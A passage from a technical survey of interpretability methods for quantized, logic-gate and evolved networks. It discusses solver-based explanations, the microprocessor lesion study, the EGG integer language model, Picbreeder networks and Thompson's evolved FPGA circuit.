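| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

Rounded to 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than the original model, although almost a fifth of its features had degraded. Features with high peak activations mostly survived. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods might preserve more features. A new autoencoder trained on the rounded model might also recover some features that the old one missed. Still, researchers should not assume that features found in a full-precision model describe the rounded version that a company deploys.

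Ternary models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or +1. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) converted Qwen3.5-0.8B to ternary weights with additional training and found that some abilities declined more than others. Training with ternary weights from the start can work better. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-billion-weight model trained this way that did better overall than 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such a model has no full-precision original, so researchers would have to train probes and autoencoders on its own activations.

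### A threshold unit as a formula

Take a threshold unit with three binary inputs and weights of 1, 1 and −1, which outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 1. Of the eight possible inputs, four switch it on: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The unit is therefore equivalent to this formula:

- h = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃)

At the input (1, 1, 0), the sum is 2 and the unit is on. Changing any one input leaves it on, so testing the inputs one at a time gives each a score of zero. A backward pass gives the same scores. But the inputs matter together, since setting them all to 0 switches the unit off.

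An abductive explanation avoids this problem. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it as a minimal set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Researchers can find one by starting with all the inputs fixed and trying to release them one by one:

1. Release x₁. With x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the sum is at least 1, so the unit stays on. Leave x₁ out of the explanation.
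2. Release x₂ as well. With only x₃ = 0 fixed, the sum can be 0, so x₂ has to stay.
3. Put x₂ back and release x₃. With only x₂ = 1 fixed, the sum can again be 0, so x₃ has to stay.

The explanation is x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. Starting with x₂ would give x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and starting with x₃ would give x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. All three are correct. In larger examples, correct explanations can also differ in length, because "minimal" means only that no input can be removed from the set, and a different set may be smaller.

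For a whole network, researchers combine the formulas of all the units and give them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. At each step, they use it to search for a counterexample, which is an input that keeps the fixed values but gives a different output. If the solver proves that none exists, the fixed values guarantee the output. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* describes a version of the method for ordinary neural networks, which mixes binary and continuous variables. In a discrete network, every unit is already a yes-or-no variable.

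### Exact explanations of a digit classifier

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) applies this approach to spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The images have 784 pixels, and each network has one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons. Networks with weights of 0 or 1 distinguished three digits with 92% to 95% accuracy, and networks with ternary weights distinguished all ten with 85% to 92%.

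Their causal model has a variable for each neuron at each time step, which is true if the neuron fires and false otherwise. In the networks with weights of 0 or 1, a neuron fires if the number of connected neurons firing at that step, plus any potential left from earlier steps, reaches its threshold. These neurons do not leak, unlike the spiking neurons described earlier. Kar and colleagues proved that these rules reproduce the network's firing exactly. To explain the output at one time step, they started with the values of all 784 pixels at that step and released them one at a time.

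They compared a SAT solver with an SMT solver, which can also handle arithmetic. The difference matters because a neuron's output depends on how many of its inputs are on. In pure logic, "at least 50 of these 100 inputs are on" means that at least one of about 10²⁹ sets of 50 inputs is entirely on. An SMT solver can add up the inputs and compare the total with 50. The table gives average search times and explanation lengths.

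| Weights | Hidden neurons | SAT | SMT | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 |
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 |
| Ternary | 32 | – | 60 minutes | 280 |
| Ternary | 64 | – | 47 minutes | 432 |
| Ternary | 128 | – | 16 minutes | 437 |

The SMT solver was 44 to 209 times faster. The explanations are exact but hard for a person to use. In the largest network, an average of 437 pixels, more than half the image, had to keep their values to guarantee the output.

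Kar and colleagues also compared their explanations with sampled SHAP scores. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP scored as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. An abductive explanation never includes such a pixel, because letting its value vary does not change the output.

Sampling error explains the false positives better than SHAP's black-box approach, which Kar and colleagues blame. A disconnected pixel has an exact Shapley value of zero, and the share of false positives fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million. The other sampling method described earlier, restoring pixels in random orders, would give every disconnected pixel exactly zero because restoring it never changes the output. The comparison is therefore good evidence against trusting small SHAP scores, but it does not show that every method based on forward passes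 has this problem.

### Questions about every possible input

Solvers can also prove that no input produces a given behavior, which sampling cannot do. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, could receive different predictions. They built a formula with two copies of a logic gate network and had a SAT solver either find such a pair or prove that none exists.

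They considered only confident predictions. They measured confidence as the share of switched-on output gates that belong to the winning class. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence above which the solver could rule out unequal treatment. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and made predictions from tables of personal data, such as credit records. For two example networks, one of them among the largest, every query took less than 10 seconds.

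The search had a limit of eight hours per network, however, and it failed on the German Credit dataset once the layers had more than 100 gates. This dataset has 16 attributes per person, while the others have seven to nine. By comparison, Yousefi and colleagues' default network for CIFAR-10 has 12 layers of about 256,000 gates each, or roughly three million gates.

The scaling is poor because each added binary input doubles the number of possible combinations. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Solvers rule out large groups of inputs at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially. The number of steps in Kar and colleagues' algorithm grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, but each step is a solver query that may itself take exponentially long. Their search times did not rise steadily with the number of hidden neurons,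 so these small networks are a poor guide to how long a large one would take.

Some researchers hope to avoid solvers by making the formula itself easy to read. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained networks of AND, OR and NOT operations that produce IF-THEN rules for medical and industrial data. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes its trained model as a human-readable formula. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also describes such networks as directly interpretable, but reports that they are hard to train and soon stop improving. The formula must also be short enough to read, because nobody can read three million gates one by one, even though each gate is simple.

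### Recording and lesioning a microprocessor

A computer chip presents the same difficulty, but engineers already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this knowledge to test the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and they could record or change the state of any of them while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

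The lesion experiment tested whether each game still drew its first frame when a single transistor was forced permanently on. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The remaining transistors had no effect. The transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, and whether a game fails depends on which operations it happens to use, so it would be naive to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

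They also tried several methods that only read the transistors' activity:

- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five examples they show is directly related to brightness.
- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting the activity of many transistors together.
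- **Granger causality.** This method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and found a connection between two independent parts of the instruction decoder in Donkey Kong.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** They summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for reading or writing memory.

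The last method found real signals, but none of the methods revealed the chip's basic cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data of the same kind would not have helped.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary more in their responses than chips do and have far more redundancy. This objection matters less for artificial networks, which usually give the same output for the same input and let researchers repeat any experiment.

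Another reply, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), argues that lesioning elements one at a time is misleading because the effects spread through the network and the elements do not act independently. The three-input threshold unit shows how this can happen, since no single change switched it off. Lesioning sets of transistors together would reveal such joint effects, but would not explain them if the only measurement were whether a game starts.

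Jonas and Kording suggest two improvements that need no derivatives: controlling exactly which instructions the chip carries out, and searching for parts it is likely to contain, such as adders. Activation patching can combine the two, as in the earlier test for a carry in a language model. Suppose researchers suspect that a wire carries a one from the lowest binary digit to the next. They could copy its state from a run on 3 + 1, which needs this carry, into a run on 2 + 1, which does not. If they are right, the answer should change from 3 to 5, because a carry at that position is worth 2. That change would be much better evidence about the wire's function than a failed game.

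Reading and overwriting are therefore enough to test a specific hypothesis about a discrete machine. Researchers can test small parts on every possible input. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and an incoming carry has 131,072 possible inputs, and a simulation of the adder alone can run through them quickly. Finding a hypothesis to test is harder, and Jonas and Kording's recordings and lesions did not show which transistors formed the adder.

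## Evolved systems

Jonas and Kording studied a chip that engineers had designed from known parts, but evolutionary search can produce working systems that nobody designed. It only runs candidates, scores them and varies the best ones, so it works on smooth networks, integer networks and physical circuits. An evolved system may therefore have ordinary derivatives, zero derivatives or no known equations.

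### How evolutionary search works

Evolution strategies start with one set of weights, θ, and repeat three steps:

1. Make N copies of the weights and add random noise, σεᵢ, to each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation to get Zᵢ.
3. Move the weights towards the noise that scored well: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

σ sets the size of the noise and α the size of the step. The update uses the random-direction estimate described earlier, applied to weights instead of activations. Because the scores come from forward passes, the network can contain discontinuous functions, integers or calls to other software.

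The noise takes up a lot of memory in large networks, because every copy needs its own. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds the noise for each weight matrix from two vectors. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights.

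Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates instead of a single set of weights. They score every candidate, favor high scorers when choosing parents, combine parts of two parents, and make a few random changes. A candidate can be any string of symbols, such as the switch settings of a chip, so there may be no continuous weights to differentiate.

Gradients can sometimes be used to analyze a network that was trained without them. Some evolved networks consist of smooth units, and every method in the earlier sections applies to them. Others consist of integers or logic gates, whose derivatives are zero or undefined. In evolved hardware, it may even be unclear which physical quantities perform the computation.

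### A language model made of integers

Sarkar and colleagues used their method to train the Evolved Generative GRU, or EGG, a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, carries a hidden state from each character to the next instead of using attention. EGG has six layers, each with a state of 256 numbers, and about 4.9 million weights. Its weights and the activations that pass from one step to the next are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127.

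EGG has no activation functions such as the ReLU. When it multiplies a vector u of 256 activations by a weight matrix M, it computes:

- output = uM / 256, rounded down and clipped to the range from −127 to 127

Sarkar and colleagues rely on this clipping to make the model nonlinear, although other steps are technically nonlinear too. The gates multiply activations together, layer normalisation divides by the average size of the activations, and rounding adds small jumps throughout.

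The researchers trained the model by comparing pairs of copies, adding noise to the weights of one copy and subtracting the same noise from the other. After every 100 characters, they added up the noise, reversing its sign for each pair in which the second copy had predicted the text better. A weight moved up or down by 1 if its total passed a threshold. Unlike the usual training of binary networks, this method needs no full-precision copy of the weights.

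With 1,048,576 copies, EGG reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation with the same data batch size, reached 3.58. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 9.5% and 8.4% for the correct next character. EGG needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, not the adaptive optimisers that are standard for transformers. The result is good evidence that evolution strategies can train an integer language model from scratch, but weak evidence that they are better than backpropagation.

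### Which methods would work on EGG

No study appears to have examined EGG's internals, so the following is inferred from its design. Suppose the sum uM is 5,000 for one unit. Dividing by 256 gives 19.5, which rounds down to 19, and the output stays at 19 until the sum reaches 5,120. The derivative is therefore zero, as it is for a threshold unit. If the sum is 40,000, the output is clipped to 127 and stays there unless the sum falls below 32,512.

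The natural smooth approximation removes the rounding and keeps the clipping. Its slope is 1/256 between the clipping limits and zero outside them, like a ReLU that is flat at both ends.

| Method | On EGG itself | On the smooth stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, differences of means, ordinary sparse autoencoders | Work unchanged | Not needed |
| Activation patching, occlusion, Shapley sampling | Work unchanged | Not needed |
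| Steering | Works after rounding to integers | Not needed |
| Saliency, integrated gradients, attribution patching | Fail, because the gradients are zero | Work, except through clipped values |
| Distributed alignment search, learned masks, end-to-end autoencoders | Fail to learn | Can learn |
| Methods that explain or block attention | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Activations with 255 possible values are much easier to handle than binary ones, because a sparse autoencoder can treat them as ordinary vectors and steering can change them in fairly small steps. Patching would also be practical, because EGG passes information between characters only through its hidden state. That state has 6 × 256 = 1,536 numbers, so testing each one separately takes that many patched runs.

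Finite differences are less convenient. EGG's weights have a typical size of about 16 at the start of training, so raising one input by 1 changes the sum by about 16. Moving the output by one unit takes a change about 16 times larger. Most such input changes would therefore leave the output unchanged, so researchers would have to change inputs by larger amounts or change many at once.

An attribution graph would need the smooth stand-in and some frozen values. For one piece of text, researchers could freeze the gates, the normalisation denominators and the clipped values. The remaining steps would then be linear, and differences due to rounding could go into error terms. The graph would not show why a gate had a particular value, just as graphs of transformers do not show why the frozen attention patterns have the values they do.

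The stand-in may also behave differently from EGG. Rounding down lowers a value by half a unit on average, or about 3% of a typical activation at the start of training. In layer normalisation, rounding an average size of 12.9 down to 12 makes the output 7.5% larger. The hidden state could carry these errors from character to character.

Evolution strategies score the integer model with its rounding in place, so training can make use of the rounding. Sarkar and colleagues mention an earlier network by Jakob Foerster that had no activation functions and relied on floating-point rounding errors for its nonlinearity. Without rounding, that network would be a linear function and could not reproduce the original behaviour. As with logic gate networks, researchers should therefore compare the integer model's activations with those of its differentiable stand-in before trusting the stand-in's gradients.

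### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of evolved and gradient-trained networks, used networks with smooth units. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each network draws one image, computing each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents, without having to aim for a particular image. The software then varied the chosen networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections.

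One of the results was an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that produced it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to produce the same image, and the two skulls looked identical.

They compared the networks in two ways, neither of which requires a derivative:

- **Neuron maps.** They recorded a neuron's activation at every pixel and displayed the values as an image. Because the network has so few possible inputs, the map shows everything the neuron does.
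- **Weight sweeps.** They changed one weight gradually, left the others alone, and redrew the image at each value.

In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the maps matched from the early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate can produce this symmetry, because it has the same value at x and −x. Any later neuron that depends on x only through this function is also symmetric. Varying one weight opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink.

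The maps of the gradient-trained network were a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves matched only in the final output. Sweeping the network's weights distorted the skull without producing recognisable changes. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network stores the same regularity in several places and mixes it with unrelated ones. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

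Both networks are differentiable, so gradient methods can run on either, but some of these methods could not detect the difference between them. Saliency and integrated gradients, when applied to the inputs, give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however different their neurons are.

The study is weaker evidence about what caused the difference. It examines three images in depth, all from small networks, and Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways. People selected the images, the networks started small and grew, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with fixed target images and no human selection. That experiment produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals, so the open-ended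 search may matter more than the absence of gradients.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the gradient-trained network has orderly features spread across several neurons. They looked at combinations of neurons found by principal component analysis and changed the weights in random directions, and the network still looked disorganised. They chose the sweeps in the paper to show each network at its best, but also released all the others.

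Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Picbreeder networks by gradient descent. They trained each network on part of an image to produce a variation, such as a skull with its mouth open, then trained it back to the original, repeating this many times. The rest of the image deteriorated much less in the evolved networks than in the gradient-trained copies. This advantage depended on choosing variations that suited the evolved network's structure. In a simpler test, training a hand-built network toward a target too far from its current function could break its structure.

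### Language models fine-tuned by evolution strategies

Evolution strategies can also fine-tune ordinary language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used only 30 noisy copies per step for models with billions of weights, while earlier work used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The fine-tuned models are transformers with smooth units, so gradient-based methods still work on them. Recent studies of these models have mostly examined how fine-tuning changes their weights.

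Hoy, Wang and Pan (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies. The two methods moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

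The explanation is that most directions in weight space barely affect the score. Along these directions, each update is pure noise, and the noise accumulates as a random walk. After T steps with d weights, the expected distance is approximately:

- distance = α√(Td/N)

With α = 0.00075, N = 30, T = 100 and d = 4 billion, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured value was 173.0. Almost all the movement is therefore unrelated to the task, which also explains why models on the straight line between the two solutions still performed well.

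Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would mostly show this noise. Copying selected changes into the original model is more informative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) did this with the largest changes from a model tuned by evolution strategies. The top 5% of changes recovered most of the improvement, and adding the rest made little difference. The test requires only forward passes.

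Researchers disagree about whether the large weight changes damage other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. With evolution strategies, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, fell by about 10% from its best level, but it stayed stable with GRPO. The researchers attribute the drop to the size and spread of the weight changes.

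*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that this result could reflect overfitting, because it comes from one model, one small training set and one other benchmark. Hoy and colleagues' results support some caution. After all four tasks, evolution strategies had lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points and raised the score on an instruction-following test by 2.2, while GRPO had raised the knowledge score by 0.8 and lowered the instruction-following score by 1.3. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor guide to which abilities the model has lost.

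Neither Hoy and colleagues nor Abdi and colleagues traced features or circuits. Researchers could next run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and patch activations from one into the other. They could also check whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model still describes the fine-tuned one, as Duan did for rounded models.

### An evolved circuit with hidden connections

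Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, applied a genetic algorithm to a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and wiring can be reconfigured by software. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, in which each cell computes a logic function and can pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits determined the functions and the wiring.

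The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a tone of 1 kilohertz and another for a tone of 10 kilohertz. It had no clock or outside timing components, and each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, far less than one cycle of either tone. Thompson started with 50 random strings and tested each on the real chip. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts had failed because they registered only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

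After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones without visible errors. Earlier circuits had output intermediate voltages and oscillations too fast for the chip's logic, so the cells were not working simply as the logic gates the chip's makers had designed them to be.

Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded every cell without a path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then used a program that repeated three steps:

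1. Choose a cell at random and clamp its output to a constant 0 or 1.
2. Test the circuit on the tones again.
3. Keep the clamp if the circuit works as well as before, and remove it otherwise.

Thompson's overwriting experiment built up a set of unnecessary cells. Some cells had individual effects too small for the program to detect, but clamping all of them together noticeably harmed the circuit. Thompson had to check these cases by watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

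Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them had no connected path to the output. One of these produced a signal that no other cell received, yet clamping it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

Other tests showed that the circuit depended on physical details. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

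A recording of every cell's 0s and 1s would have left out this circuit's intermediate voltages and any coupling through the power supply, so a probe, sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on that recording could have missed part of the mechanism. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem because their simulation included everything that affected the simulated processor.

A smooth version of the logic gates would not have helped either, because it would also have left out the influence of the unconnected cells. The voltages presumably vary smoothly, but calculating their derivatives would require equations for all the relevant electrical interactions. Clamping revealed the cells' influence because Thompson changed the real circuit and measured its final output, whatever route the effect took. To learn how the unconnected cells affected the output, researchers would need to measure the voltages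 in the cells and along the supply lines.
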